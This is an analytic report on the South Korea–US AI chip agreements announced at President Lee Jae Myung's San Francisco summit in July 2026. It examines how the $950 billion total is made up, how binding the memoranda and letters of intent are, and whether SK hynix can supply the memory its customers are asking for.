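# The $950 billion South Korea–US AI deals of July 2026: what was signed and how much is binding

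## The San Francisco summit and the terms needed to follow the deals

On July 24, 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung hosted an artificial intelligence summit in San Francisco, where Korean industrial groups and American technology companies announced a series of agreements on computer chips. Lee's office valued these at $950 billion over five years. Of that, $750 billion is for memory chips that SK Group, the parent of the chipmaker SK hynix and the phone company SK Telecom, plans to sell to Nvidia and other technology companies. The other $200 billion is for an agreement between Samsung Electronics and the American chip designer Broadcom. The announcements also included plans for data centers, robots, cars and business software.

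It is unclear whether the $950 billion represents investment, orders or something less firm. Lee told the summit that he was announcing "a major AI investment initiative". Kim Yong-beom, his chief of staff for policy, told reporters afterwards that the buyers in the chip agreements were placing advance orders for memory. "This is not an investment," he said, as quoted in The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment*. But the day's two largest documents were a letter of intent and a memorandum of understanding, which companies usually sign before there is any order.

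### The day in San Francisco

San Francisco was the first stop on Lee's eleven-day trip, which continued to South America. Before the summit, he met four American chief executives one after another at a hotel, as Choi (2026) reports in *President Lee Jae Myung conducts sales diplomacy in the U.S*. Lee asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic to invest in Korea. He asked Sam Altman of OpenAI how a country should distribute wealth in the AI era, and Altman favored giving the public a share in corporate gains over simple cash support. Lee and Jensen Huang of Nvidia discussed the delivery of processors that Nvidia had promised Korea in 2025. Hock Tan of Broadcom said he wanted to expand cooperation with Korea.

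The talk with Amodei was apparently the most concrete. By Kim's account in The Korea Herald, Amodei called South Korea currently the best place to build an AI data center quickly, said that "regulatory approvals are key", and asked for Lee's help in getting them. Kim came away thinking Anthropic might go well beyond the data center capacity it had agreed to pursue.

The summit followed at the Midway, an events venue, with about 230 business leaders, researchers, startup founders, investors and students attending. According to Nvidia's running log of the day, Lee was joined on stage by the same four Americans, the chairmen of Samsung Electronics (Lee Jae-yong), SK Group (Chey Tae-won) and Hyundai Motor Group (Chung Euisun), and Lee Hae-jin, the founder of the Korean internet company Naver. Microsoft, a prospective SK hynix customer, had nobody in that line-up, but Rani Borkar, who runs its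 Azure hardware business, joined Lee, Huang, Tan and the Korean executives for dinner.

Kim then announced the results and presented them as foreign backing for the megaprojects, three investment programs that Korea had announced in June. The programs cover chips, AI data centers and physical AI, which controls machines such as robots, vehicles and factory equipment.

### The Declaration, and the absence of Washington

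Lee also used the summit to present the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2026). It is a speech by one president, delivered in the first person and ending with "Thank you", rather than a joint text signed by governments.

Lee set out four aims. Korea would become an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain, chiefly through memory chips. It would put AI to use faster than any other country, helped by an "AI for All" program that Lee plans to launch in late 2026 for all 50 million citizens. It would help other countries build AI tools suited to their own languages and industries. It would also spread the benefits at home through an "AI Universal Basic Society". Lee proposed "a cooperative global framework" but only invited his listeners to join it. Nobody else signed the Declaration, and neither the companies nor any foreign state took on a duty under it.

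The US government signed none of the company deals, and every American party to them is a private business. Samsung (2026) listed representatives of the Korean government, but no American officials, among those present for its agreement with Broadcom. Ramage's *What the San Francisco AI Summit Means for U.S.-Korea Tech Cooperation*, a preview from the day before the summit, also treated the meeting as a matter of private-sector partnership between the two countries. The July deals differ in this respect from the $350 billion pledge of 2025, in which South Korea committed to invest in the United States in return for lower tariffs.

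### What the companies are buying and selling

Most of the chip deals involve AI accelerators, which are processors built for AI calculations. Nvidia sells general-purpose accelerators called graphics processing units (GPUs). *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam and Lee, 2026) explains that Broadcom designs custom accelerators for individual cloud companies.

An accelerator is only useful if data reaches it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the transfer by stacking memory chips in layers and placing the stack beside the processor. The generation now shipping is HBM4, which Samsung began mass-producing in February 2026. Samsung sent customers samples of the next generation, HBM4E, in May. SK hynix's HBM4 goes into Vera Rubin, the Nvidia system that several of the planned Korean data centers will run on.

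HBM also uses more silicon wafer per bit than conventional memory, according to TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026), because the individual chips are larger, the stacks have more layers and the assembly is more complex. When a manufacturer shifts capacity to HBM, less remains for servers, personal computers and phones. HBM buyers have few alternatives to Samsung and SK hynix. Ramage puts the two companies' combined market share at about 80 percent, and Chanlett-Avery and Lee, of the Asia Society, put it at roughly 90 percent. Either share is large enough to explain much of why American executives attended the summit.

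The Samsung deal covers more than memory. Broadcom designs its accelerators but relies on a foundry, a business that makes chips other companies design, to manufacture them. Samsung runs a foundry and offers Broadcom its 2-nanometer and later production processes (the figure names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller means newer). Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory chips closely together in one unit. Samsung wants to sell memory, manufacturing and packaging to the same customer. SK has no comparable manufacturing offer and instead combines its memory with data centers.

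Companies state the size of an AI data center in electrical power, usually in megawatts or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 megawatts). Nvidia calls a large data center built to train and run AI models an AI factory. It equates the 200 megawatts planned at Naver's site in the city of Sejong with about 100,000 GPUs, or 2 kilowatts for each GPU and the equipment around it. Kim announced about 5 GW of data centers and roughly 2 million GPUs in all, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. The two ratios need not agree. TrendForce interprets the 2 million as the equivalent number of B200s, a chip from Nvidia's previous generation, so the number of processors in the finished buildings could differ considerably even if the power does not.

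### Three kinds of document

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of what the parties intend to do, and courts usually cannot enforce it as a contract. Samsung and Broadcom signed an MOU, and The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom* describes their deal as a statement of intent rather than a binding contract.

A letter of intent (LOI) goes a step further on paper, because the parties state that they intend to conclude a contract. It usually binds them only on side matters such as confidentiality. Nvidia (2026) used this term in its joint announcement with SK Group for the documents behind their partnership of more than $500 billion. The Korea Herald called the same documents a memorandum of understanding in its caption to a photograph of the signing. Reporters covering these deals use the two labels loosely, and a document's wording matters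 more than its title.

A long-term agreement (LTA), by contrast, is an actual supply contract. It runs for several years, usually five, reserves quantities for the buyer and sets rules for the price. Memory makers have traditionally negotiated with customers every quarter, with prices that swing as stocks rise and fall. An LTA gives the buyer a claim on future output, and the manufacturer can order equipment knowing that the buyer has promised to take the chips. Money Today (2026) reported in late July that SK hynix had concluded LTA negotiations with more than ten customers. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that some of SK hynix's long-term deals also involve customer deposits, so the buyer has money at stake from the start.

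At his briefing, Kim spoke of five-year purchase agreements and "advance contracts", terms that fit an LTA but not the MOU and the LOI from the summit. They may well describe the agreements the companies hope to reach, and perhaps what some of SK hynix's customers had already signed.

### The agreements

Some newspapers apply the $950 billion to everything the companies announced that day. The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026), for example, gives it as the value of a series of cooperation projects. A summary on the presidential office's website, Nguyen's *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (2026), attaches the sum to the semiconductor partnership and mentions data centers and physical AI separately. TrendForce also excludes the 5 GW of data centers from the total. The last column of the table follows this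 narrower reading.

| Korean party | Foreign party | Sector | Form of agreement | Stated value | Counts toward the $950 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Group (SK hynix, SK Telecom) | Nvidia | Memory; data centers of up to 2 GW | LOI | More than $500 billion | Yes, within SK's $750 billion |
| SK hynix | Microsoft | Server memory | Agreement to pursue a supply partnership | None | Probably, within SK's $750 billion |
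| SK Group | Other technology companies, not named | Memory | Not specified | The rest of SK's $750 billion | Yes |
| Samsung Electronics | Broadcom | Memory, foundry, advanced packaging | MOU | More than $200 billion | Yes, as $200 billion |
| SK Telecom | Anthropic | Gigawatt-scale data center | MOU | None | No |
| SK Telecom | Amazon Web Services | Data centers | Expansion of an existing partnership | None | No |
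| Naver | Nvidia | Data center in Sejong | Planned investment | $1 billion | No |
| Naver | Brookfield (Canada) | Data center in Sejong | Nonbinding term sheet | Up to $9 billion | No |
| Hyundai Motor Group | Nvidia | Robots | Joint development plan | None | No |
| Hyundai Motor Group | Waymo | Self-driving cars | Continued partnership | None | No |
| Samsung SDS | Anthropic | Business software | Strategic partnership agreement | None | No |
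| KAIST (a technology university) | Nvidia | AI research | Joint laboratory | None | No |
| Ministry of Science and ICT | AMD | Computing infrastructure | MOU | None | No |
| National Pension Service | Six US venture capital firms | Start-up investment | MOUs | None | No |

The first row is uncertain because Nvidia and SK gave a single value for a partnership that includes both memory and a data center project, while Kim counted SK's $750 billion as memory supply alone. The Microsoft entry is also a guess, though a less uncertain one. Its agreement concerns memory, but Kim spoke of "other global technology companies" without giving a breakdown.

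The Amazon entry is also tentative. Kim called it an agreement, but The Asia Business Daily's *SK to Launch USD 750 Billion AI Infrastructure Partnership* describes a separate meeting at which the two companies discussed extending cooperation that began with a data center in Ulsan.

Some of the foreign money would come from a Canadian investment firm, Brookfield, which could supply up to nine tenths of the $10 billion that Kim announced for Naver. In its announcement with Naver and Brookfield, Nvidia (2026) described Brookfield's part as a nonbinding term sheet, which is a list of proposed financing terms.

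Several of the smaller entries have little to do with chip sales. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) plans a common platform with Nvidia for developing robots. Samsung SDS, Samsung's business software company, will help sell and install Claude in Korea. Korean public bodies were parties to only two entries, and neither was signed on the day of the summit. The science ministry signed with the chip designer AMD on July 23, according to MLex's *South Korea, AMD agree to cooperate on heterogeneous AI computing infrastructure* (2026), and the pension service signed with the venture capital firms on July 25.

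OpenAI does not appear in the table, although Altman spoke at the summit. He met Chey on July 24 and planned to meet Samsung's Lee Jae-yong the following morning. *Sam Altman* (Han, 2026) reports that memory was a subject of both meetings but mentions no new signature, and Kim's list of results contains none either. OpenAI's Korean agreements are older. In October 2025 it signed an MOU with the science ministry on data centers outside the Seoul area, and agreements with SK Telecom and three Samsung companies to explore further sites (OpenAI, *Samsung and SK join Stargate*). OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) describes another deal, made in June 2026.

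The table may understate Anthropic's deals. According to DealStreetAsia's *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950b deals*, a Reuters report, Amodei said the company had signed supply deals with Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, but he gave no amounts or dates. It is unclear whether SK's $750 billion includes any of that supply.

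## How the $950 billion total is made up

Kim reached the $950 billion total by adding SK Group's $750 billion to Samsung's $200 billion. The Asia Business Daily puts SK's part at about 1,085 trillion won, and The Korea Herald puts Samsung's at about 290 trillion. Together these make the 1,375 trillion won that Kim announced.

Neither amount is exact. Samsung wrote of more than $200 billion, but Kim left out the "more than". Both amounts cover five years, but the evidence for that period is better for Samsung than for SK. The Ministry of Science and ICT dated the Samsung deal to 2026–2030, according to *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력* (서, 2026). That period includes 2026, although more than half of the year had passed when Samsung and Broadcom signed. NVIDIA and SK gave no period in their joint announcement, so the main evidence for SK's five years is Kim's briefing.

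### What lies outside the total

The two amounts already add up to $950 billion, so the total cannot include Naver's $10 billion data center project, which would bring it to $960 billion. Kim gave the size of the other data centers only in gigawatts, and the robot and software deals have no stated value.

The science ministry counted six agreements between Korean and foreign companies and gave values for three of them: $200 billion for Samsung and Broadcom, $500 billion for SK hynix and SK Telecom with Nvidia, and $10 billion for Naver. Without Naver, these add up to $700 billion, which is $250 billion short of the $950 billion total. The ministry listed no agreement worth $250 billion. SK hynix's memory agreement with Microsoft presumably supplies some of the difference, but the ministry gave no amount for it.

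### Memory, or memory and a data center?

A bigger problem is what SK's $750 billion covers. Kim said it was all memory supply. TrendForce includes SK's "$500-billion-plus" partnership with Nvidia in that total, which would be at least two thirds of it. But the companies say the partnership also covers SK Telecom's AI factory of up to 2 GW, and they published no split between memory and the factory. If TrendForce is right, Kim's description and the companies' description cannot both be correct.

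Other Korean officials have in effect sided with the companies. The science ministry's $500 billion figure covers memory purchases, the 2 GW of data centers and priority access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, went further in a Facebook post about the summit dinner. He described the whole $750 billion as a chip supply and data center partnership with Nvidia, and also counted Hyundai's robot and self-driving plans toward the $950 billion (Kim Hyun-ah, 2026, *“Another bottle of beer?” Jensen Huang’s joke*).

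SK describes the $750 billion deal as a partnership in AI infrastructure, according to The Asia Business Daily, and the agreements it listed include data center plans with Anthropic and Amazon. Kim's description of the deal as "memory supply" therefore looks like a simplification, though memory may account for nearly all the money, and Nvidia and SK may have included the data center without pricing it.

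Nvidia would pay SK hynix for memory, while SK Telecom or its investors would pay Nvidia for the Vera Rubin systems in SK Telecom's data centers. A total that includes both payments measures how much business the two groups would do with each other, but it overstates what Korean chipmakers would earn.

The total would also count some of that business twice. Nvidia could buy a stack of HBM4 from SK hynix and then sell it to SK Telecom inside a finished Vera Rubin system. The total would include the stack's price once as memory and again as part of the system.

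Naver's project gives a rough guide to the amounts. If its $10 billion pays for the 200 megawatts planned at Sejong, a gigawatt costs $50 billion, and SK Telecom's 2 GW would cost about $100 billion. Memory would then account for about $400 billion of the Nvidia partnership and at most $650 billion of SK's total. This estimate is crude because Naver may spend part of the money on later phases and SK Telecom may build less than 2 GW. But it suggests that most of the $750 billion is for memory, whichever description is right.

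SK Telecom's 2 GW apparently also belongs to the 5 GW of data centers that Kim announced separately, so adding an estimated cost for the 5 GW to the $950 billion risks counting SK Telecom's part twice. 叶's *韩国绑定美国AI产业链！三星、SK海力士与英伟达、博通等签9500亿美元芯片大单* presents the Nvidia–SK partnership as an infrastructure plan on top of $950 billion in memory sales. This could lead to a larger error, because a reader who added the two would get $1.45 trillion.

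### The buyers behind the other $250 billion

Subtracting the Nvidia partnership from SK's $750 billion leaves slightly less than $250 billion. Kim Soyeon (2026), in *SK Forms 1,100 Trillion Won AI Memory and Factory Alliance with NVIDIA*, attributes this remainder to Microsoft, Anthropic and others but does not give individual amounts.

Among SK's other summit partners, only Microsoft has an agreement that concerns memory. SK hynix would supply Microsoft's data centers with server memory over the medium to long term, and the two companies would test new products together in working servers. Anthropic's supply deal with SK hynix, which Amodei mentioned, may also account for some of the remainder.

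Much of the rest may come from LTAs that SK hynix had finished negotiating with unnamed customers by late July. If SK included these contracts in its $750 billion, buyers had probably agreed to part of the total before Lee arrived in San Francisco. Neither SK nor Kim published a list that would confirm this.

The remainder also depends on what the $750 billion measures. If Kim was right that all of it is memory, but only $400 billion of the Nvidia partnership is memory, the other buyers would have to account for $350 billion.

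### Investment, initiatives, supply or cooperation

The Korean government usually calls the $950 billion "cooperation", a vague term that leaves open who pays whom. News outlets often replaced it with more definite terms.

"Investment" is the most misleading of these replacements. 凤凰网's *周末突发，芯片巨头集体宣布，6万亿计划曝光* (2026) gives $950 billion as the total investment in the projects, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap. Yonhap's English story in The Korea Times describes the cooperation projects only as "worth" that amount. Readers who mistake Kim's advance orders for investment will expect companies to spend $950 billion on factories and equipment.

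"Initiatives" is vaguer and less misleading. Gulf Times' *Samsung, SK Group seal $950bn deals as Korea hosts AI powers* (2026), a Reuters story, uses both "initiatives" and "deals". MLex's *South Korea unveils nearly $1tr in AI initiatives at San Francisco event* (2026) adds that purchases of high-end memory by Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft make up most of the value, which is probably the best short description any outlet gave.

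"Supply" nearly describes SK's part of the total but fits Samsung's less well, because Samsung's agreement also includes manufacturing and packaging. 叶, citing Reuters, leaves these out by describing the entire $950 billion as memory chips, including $200 billion for Broadcom.

News reports also disagreed about what the total covered, sometimes within one newspaper. On July 26, The Korea Times ran two stories with the same total. Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*, said it covered chips. Nam and Lee said it covered AI partnerships generally and named Hyundai among the companies. Only Yi's version matches Kim's addition.

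### Why the won figures differ

Korean reports put the same $950 billion at anything from 1,375 trillion to 1,400 trillion won. The differences come from exchange rates and rounding.

| Total in won | Who used it | Implied won per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1,375 trillion | Kim, at his briefing | 1,447 |
| 1,389.9 trillion | ZDNet Korea | 1,463 |
| 1,391 trillion | Newsway | 1,464 |
| 1,400 trillion | Yonhap, in a headline | 1,474 (rounded total) |

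The ZDNet Korea figure is from 전 (2026), *삼성·SK, 글로벌 AI 공급망 핵심축으로…빅테크와 1389조원 협력 시동*, the Newsway figure from 유 (2026), *국내 기업·글로벌 빅테크, 9500억달러 AI 반도체 협력 추진한다*, and the Yonhap headline from 한 (2026), *한미 빅테크 1천400조원 AI 동맹…반도체·AI공급망 구축 본격화(종합)*. Kim did not explain his rate. He may have used an older one, since most reporters converting dollars that weekend used about 1,463 to 1,465 won. Kim Hyun-ah's article converts the $950 billion at 1,447 won to the dollar, but Nvidia's $1 billion investment in Naver at 1,463.

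The gap between 1,375 trillion and 1,391 trillion won is about $11 billion, slightly more than the value of Naver's whole project, so readers could easily mistake it for an extra deal.

### How large the sum is beside the companies' revenue

Spread evenly over five years, SK's $750 billion comes to $150 billion a year. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be 418 trillion won, or $286 billion at 1,463 won to the dollar. The $150 billion is about 52 percent of that. Without the $100 billion guessed above for the data center, the share would be about 45 percent.

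The amount is very large but conceivable. At third-quarter prices and volumes, SK hynix would have to sell roughly half its output to the buyers Kim had in mind. SK hynix is already Nvidia's largest memory supplier, according to 叶, and much of the $150 billion may be business it would have done anyway.

The comparison depends heavily on the quarter because memory prices were at a peak in the autumn of 2026, so the table repeats it for earlier quarters at the same exchange rate. Second-quarter revenue is from 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. Revenue for the first quarter of 2026 and the third quarter of 2025 follows from the nine-month total and the growth rate in 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

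| Quarter | SK hynix revenue (trillion won) | Four such quarters | $150 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 24.4 | $67 billion | 224% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 52.6 | $144 billion | 104% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 79.3 | $217 billion | 69% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 104.6 | $286 billion | 52% |

In 2025, $150 billion would have been more than twice what SK hynix earned in a year. Higher prices seem to explain most of the growth in revenue since then. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue rose 328 percent, while operating costs (revenue minus operating profit) rose only about 63 percent. Costs are an imperfect measure of output, but they should have risen much more if the growth had come mainly from making more chips.

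In July TrendForce expected contract prices for server memory to rise by 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter, and thought they might keep rising, more slowly, through the second half of 2027. If prices instead fell back to their 2025 level, $750 billion would buy far more chips. Kim did not say what prices he had assumed, so it is impossible to tell how many chips the figure represents.

Samsung's $200 billion agreement with Broadcom is modest by comparison, at $40 billion a year. Samsung's chip division took in 147.1 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Four such quarters would be worth $402 billion, about ten times the agreement's annual value. The same caveat about prices applies, because memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of the quarter's revenue.

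The remaining 6.4 trillion won, which covers both the foundry and Samsung's own chip designs, comes to about $17.5 billion a year, less than half of Broadcom's $40 billion. Either memory makes up most of the Broadcom agreement, or Samsung expects its foundry to grow several times over by 2030.

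## SK hynix's memory supply to Nvidia, Microsoft and other buyers

SK Group's $750 billion depends mostly on what SK hynix can make. The company sells AI data centers HBM, the memory beside the accelerator; server DRAM, the working memory beside the central processor (CPU); and solid-state drives, which store data permanently. According to SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share listing, the company took 56.4 percent of the world's HBM revenue and 29.1 percent of all DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Three producers together took more than 90 percent of DRAM revenue, so a large buyer that SK hynix turns away has few alternatives besides Samsung and the American company Micron.

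### How a stack of memory is made

HBM starts as DRAM. In a cleanroom, machines build circuits on a 12-inch silicon wafer in several hundred steps. The manufacturer then tests the chips and cuts the wafer into individual pieces, called dies. After that, an ordinary memory die needs only a protective package and a final test.

For HBM, SK hynix stacks 8 or 12 DRAM dies on a base die and connects them with through-silicon vias, which are microscopic holes in the silicon with electrodes running through them. It also fills the gaps between the dies with a liquid that hardens and protects the circuits. This carries heat away better than laying a film between the dies.

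HBM uses more wafers than ordinary memory partly because its dies are larger and partly because stacking wastes some good dies. If each of twelve layers had a 99 percent chance of joining correctly, about 11 percent of the stacks would still fail, and each failure could waste a dozen working dies. The market researcher TrendForce expected HBM's share of all DRAM wafers to rise from 18 percent in 2025 to 22 percent in 2026 and 30 percent by 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to double wafer production within five years, chief says* (2026).

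### Why memory ran short

The last slump probably caused part of the shortage. Memory prices fell from the third quarter of 2022, and SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023. It spent only 8.3 trillion won on plant and equipment that year, compared with 27.5 trillion in 2025. Chey says a new memory plant takes at least three years, so a plant not started by 2023 could not be ready in 2026.

Then AI raised demand for HBM and server DRAM at the same time. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with several tools, give the CPU more scheduling and data handling, which requires more memory. Producers had already moved cleanroom space and money to HBM. In October 2025, analysts quoted in The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025) warned that this shift could cause a shortage of traditional chips. The research firm Gartner, which SK hynix cites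 in its prospectus, estimated that ordinary DRAM cost 45 percent more in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and forecast a rise of 198 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

In June 2026, some American buyers sued SK hynix and two other memory makers in California, alleging that the companies had colluded to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM since about October 2022, partly by cutting production together and partly by shifting capacity to HBM. SK hynix intends to fight the suit, which was at an early stage when the company filed the prospectus. Each company could also have made the same cuts and shifts independently, first in response to losses and then to serve customers who paid more.

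SK hynix keeps predicting a later end to the shortage. In October 2025, it expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027 (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix*, 2025). A year later, it expected the wider memory shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). SK hynix benefits when buyers believe such forecasts, but the construction schedules make this one plausible.

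SK hynix began building its first plant at Yongin, south of Seoul, in February 2025 and expects to open the first cleanroom there in early 2027. It will then have to install and adjust the equipment, which can take more than a year to arrive when demand is high. At M15X, an extension in Cheongju, it opened the cleanroom in October 2025, started the first wafers in early 2026 and planned to reach full capacity by the end of that year, about 14 months after opening. At that pace, the first part of Yongin would reach full capacity in spring 2028, a little over three years after construction began.

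A buyer that orders only when it needs more memory will therefore wait years for it. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that when SK hynix spoke of a "super cycle" in chips, customers were already ordering a year ahead and pushing for long-term contracts.

### The Nvidia agreement

Nvidia and SK hynix announced a partnership before the summit, on June 8, 2026 (June 7 in the United States), to develop memory together for several years (NVIDIA, 2026). The work covers Vera Rubin, the Vera CPU, personal computers with Nvidia's RTX Spark and the Jetson Thor computer for robots. SK hynix would also use Nvidia's software to simulate chip designs and run digital copies of its factories.

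Huang and Chey presented this in Seoul as more than a research project. "We are securing a long-term agreement," Huang said (quoted in Nam, 2026, *SK, Nvidia form ‘long-term’ partnership for chip design, AI infrastructure*). He added that the companies were planning their products together. SK hynix can then start developing new memory while Nvidia is still designing the processor that will use it.

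Nvidia called the July memory agreement a "follow-up measure" to its existing technical partnership with SK hynix. The agreement gives Nvidia a stable supply of new AI memory, and the two companies will develop HBM and later products together.

| | June 8 | July 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory supply | Support for supply of advanced memory | Stable supply of next-generation AI memory |
| Joint development | Memory for four Nvidia product lines | HBM and other AI memory |
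| AI in chip design and factories | Included | Not mentioned |
| SK Telecom's data center | Announced alongside | Included, up to 2 GW |
| Stated value | None | More than $500 billion, data center included |

The July letters of intent mainly added a dollar value. The June partnership already covered memory supply, as SK hynix had told American investors on July 6. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* likewise treats the July letters as a combination of the June memory agreement and SK Telecom's plans.

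Neither announcement gives quantities, prices or delivery years. SK hynix apparently still settles these terms for HBM one year at a time. By October 2025 it had completed talks with key customers on HBM supply for 2026. By October 2026 it had agreed volumes and prices for 2027, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026). SK hynix did not name the customers, but Nvidia is presumably one of them.

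The 2027 terms may also explain why Nvidia would want a commitment now. SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said the new terms reflected the greater value of HBM4 and would narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM. Higher HBM prices can only narrow that gap if ordinary DRAM is currently more profitable. SK hynix could therefore earn more in the short run by using some of the wafers now allotted to Nvidia to make server memory.

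SK hynix has its own reasons to want a committed buyer, because the 2023 slump is recent and Samsung is catching up. 권 and 박 report that the investment firm Bernstein estimates Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SK hynix replied that its HBM4 yield, the share of chips that work, was above target.

The Nvidia deal is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's past purchases. If memory accounts for $400 billion of the partnership, as estimated above, Nvidia would buy $80 billion of memory a year. SK hynix's largest customer, which it does not name but is probably Nvidia, accounted for 23.9 percent of its revenue in 2025, or about $16 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, the largest customer, which may have been a different company, accounted for 14.8 percent. At the third quarter's much higher revenue, the same share would come to about $42 billion a year.

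Gartner expected all HBM makers together to earn $86 billion in 2027, only slightly more than Nvidia alone would pay SK hynix a year on average. The $400 billion total therefore looks too high unless other factors account for it. Nvidia also needs other kinds of memory for its CPUs and personal computers, most of the deliveries may come late in the five years, and HBM could become much more expensive than Gartner assumed. TrendForce thought in June that contract prices might rise severalfold by 2027.

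### The Microsoft agreement

Microsoft's agreement with SK hynix covers server memory. SK hynix makes this memory in plug-in modules of 16 to 256 gigabytes, and also offers low-power modules for AI servers. Microsoft's large cloud business needs server memory for both ordinary servers and those with accelerators.

Nam and Lee write that the companies would "explore ways" to provide Microsoft with server memory, while Kim writes that SK hynix signed a supply agreement. Both reports may be describing the same document, and neither gives a quantity or a price.

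The weaker version is more likely. According to Kim, the companies also want to develop new server memory together and set standards for it. They could hardly fix prices and volumes for products they haven't developed yet, though they could for existing ones.

Microsoft may also have signed a separate, firmer contract. SK hynix says its customers under long-term agreements include major cloud companies but does not name them. SK hynix shipped over 40 percent more server DDR5, the current standard type of memory, in the third quarter than in the second, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

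### Broadcom, Anthropic and OpenAI

Chey said in San Francisco that customers wanted far more memory than they had expected. DealStreetAsia reported him saying that Nvidia's five-year forecast might soon prove too low, and that he would not be surprised if Huang came back and said "I want more." Broadcom's Hock Tan had told him that the company's demand would probably exceed the available supply. Broadcom signed its memorandum with Samsung at the same summit, so it may well need memory from both Korean makers.

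Chey has an interest in describing demand this way, since scarcity supports SK hynix's prices. But in June he also warned that a surge in memory prices could harm the AI industry in the long term.

Chey said Anthropic was regularly asking SK which chips would be available in future. The supply deals with Samsung Electronics and SK hynix that Amodei mentioned may predate the summit, because Anthropic had already named both companies and Micron as partners when it announced a funding round in May.

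It is less obvious why Anthropic would buy memory, because a company that rents computing power gets HBM already attached to the accelerators. Anthropic would need its own supply if it designed its own chips, which Reuters had reported it was considering. Chey said Anthropic was making its own "computing power" but did not explain what he meant, and an Anthropic spokesperson said only that the company was always exploring options.

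Chey said OpenAI had urged SK to supply it with chips directly. In October 2025, OpenAI had signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK for memory to equip Stargate, its data center program. It announced then that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix were aiming for 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, far more than SK hynix's entire DRAM capacity of about 550,000.

OpenAI was asking SK for direct supply nine months after the October letters, so the letters had apparently not led to any. Altman's meetings during the summit weekend apparently produced no contract either. OpenAI could be among the unnamed customers that have signed long-term agreements with SK hynix. If it isn't, the October letters are a reason for caution about July's, which also came with a very large number and no published order.

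### Can SK hynix make enough?

At the Computex trade show in Taipei on June 2, Chey promised to double SK hynix's wafer capacity within five years. Huang wrote "Please make more" on an HBM4E wafer at the company's stand. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026), citing the Korean trade publication The Elec, explains where the extra DRAM would come from.

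| Site | Schedule | DRAM wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants in Korea | Running | About 350,000 |
| Wuxi, China | Running | About 200,000 |
| M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity planned for the end of 2026 | About 80,000 in 2027 |
| First Yongin plant | First cleanroom in early 2027 | 360,000 by the first half of 2030 |
| Total | 2030–2031 | About 990,000 |

The Yongin date looks optimistic. The plant's last cleanrooms are expected to open only by the end of 2030, according to the prospectus, and SK hynix would have to equip them after that. The risk at Wuxi is that SK hynix needs an annual US government license to ship American equipment there, and the license it described in July covered only 2026.

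Most of the later expansion was also still a plan in July. SK hynix expected to spend about 600 trillion won on four plants at Yongin, but its board had approved only 31 trillion, to build the first plant, excluding equipment. According to TrendForce, Chey has since gone further, telling the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that SK hynix wants to triple its wafer output by 2034 and that demand might still exceed supply.

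SK hynix has left itself room to slow its expansion. It is putting up the building shells earlier than planned, but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. This protects the company from another glut like that of 2022 and 2023. But buyers cannot count on the full million wafers, and The Elec found equipment suppliers cautious for the same reason.

Even if the expansion stays on schedule, most of the growth comes late. If capacity rose evenly from 550,000 to 990,000 wafers over five years, the average would be 1.4 times the present level. The supply of finished memory might grow less than wafer capacity, because HBM will use a larger share of the wafers. 董 reports that SK hynix's managers similarly said in October that more plants do not bring an equal increase in supply, and that finer circuits no longer add as much memory per wafer as they used to.

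Customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix could supply, according to *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"* (권, 2026). If SK hynix keeps splitting its wafers between products as it does now, doubling capacity by 2030 would barely satisfy the requests of October 2026. Some of these requests may be inflated, since a customer that expects to receive half its order has a reason to order double. SK hynix also said that its DRAM and HBM were practically sold out through 2029, but this includes quantities still under negotiation, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026). Signed contracts covered a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

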